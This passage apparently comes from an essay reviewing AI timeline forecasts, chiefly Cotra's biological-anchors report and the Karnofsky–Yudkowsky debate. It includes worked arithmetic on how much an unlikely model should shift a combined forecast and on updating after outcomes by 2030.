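The logic supports only the lower end of each range. If a known method would work with a certain amount of computation, TAI becomes likely by the time that amount is affordable, so the forecaster has a reason not to go too low. But a method that needs less computation could still turn up next year. Karnofsky set the upper ends on other grounds, mainly that every scenario for TAI by 2036 needed several uncertain things to go right. The upper ends have held up least well. In their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. A forecaster who shares that view and expects TAI to follow soon after would put the probability of TAI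 by 2036 above Karnofsky's range.

If Cotra's results were a bound, the true date should probably be earlier than her median. She acknowledged this, but thought other distortions pushed the opposite way, and treated the output as a rough central estimate. The criticism that the model leaves out better methods therefore counts against her median of 2050, though it would have little force against a bound.

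Yudkowsky was also suspicious because Cotra's 2020 report gave 2050, which fits an old joke among forecasters that strong AI is always thirty years away. Karnofsky answered that his own median was forty years away and that some people who used the same report had medians under fifteen. He also thought the forecasts in that tradition looked fairly good, and that Hans Moravec's 1988 prediction of human-level AI between 2010 and 2020 was much closer than the common opinion that it was nowhere in sight. The match with the joke proves little by itself, but it is a reason to examine closely any input the forecaster was free to choose, such as a weight.

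### Should an unlikely model change the total?

The debate resumed in December 2025 and January 2026, when two commentators discussed how much a forecaster should change a forecast in response to an argument that is "kind of crazy" but better than any other available. The defender of Cotra's approach thought the change could be large, because most people in 2020 had only vague opinions about when AI would arrive, and even an error-prone argument with some connection to reality can be much better than that. The defender also credited Open Philanthropy with acting early on the chance of AI within two decades, when the arguments were still weak.

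The sceptic replied that a "crazy" model, meaning one that is unlikely to be right, may be called the "best available" only because somebody has worked it out in the most detail. Poor arguments exist for every possible date, so finding one for 2050 is hardly evidence for 2050. Adding an unlikely hypothesis to the list should therefore leave the combined forecast almost unchanged.

The arithmetic favours the sceptic's rule. If a new model gets weight *m*, the new probability is

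(1 − *m*) × old probability + *m* × the model's probability,

so it can't move by more than *m*. Suppose someone gave TAI by 2050 a 20 per cent chance before reading Cotra, whose model says 46. With a weight of 5 per cent on her model they move to 21 per cent, and with a weight of 50 per cent they move to 33. The defender accepted this reasoning but disputed the premise, and gave the framework a "medium" probability of being a good way to think about the subject. So the two disagreed about *m*, and the rule can't settle that.

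Even a small weight on a model can matter for events that seemed nearly impossible. If the same person had given TAI by 2030 a 0.1 per cent chance, putting 5 per cent weight on Cotra's model, in which the chance is 8 per cent, would raise their estimate to about 0.5 per cent. That increase could justify some precautions even though the model is probably wrong.

### How much can one outcome show?

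The critic of the retrospective wanted to judge forecasts by whether they came true, and on that basis called Cotra's bad and Yudkowsky's much better. But the outcome at a single date is limited evidence about a probabilistic forecast. According to *Biological Anchors*, Cotra's report gave TAI a 10 per cent chance by 2031, so its arrival by then would not by itself show that the forecast was bad. Yudkowsky had given few numbers, but he had offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

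Cotra's distribution gave TAI about an 8 per cent chance of arriving by 2030. A reader might start out equally confident in that distribution and in a rival forecast of 50 per cent. If TAI arrives by 2030, the odds favour the rival by 50 to 8, and the reader should have 86 per cent confidence in it. If TAI doesn't arrive by then, the odds favour Cotra's distribution by 92 to 50, and the reader should have 65 per cent confidence in hers. A reader who started with 90 per cent confidence in Cotra's distribution would still have 59 per cent after an arrival by 2030.

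Her growth rates are easier to test because new measurements come out every year, and those of algorithmic progress have been far from her estimate. But she entered each rate as a single number, so the model assigned no probability to the growth that occurred. Alexander thinks that if she had entered ranges, she might have formally checked which inputs mattered most and found in 2020 how much the forecast depended on the input she had studied least.
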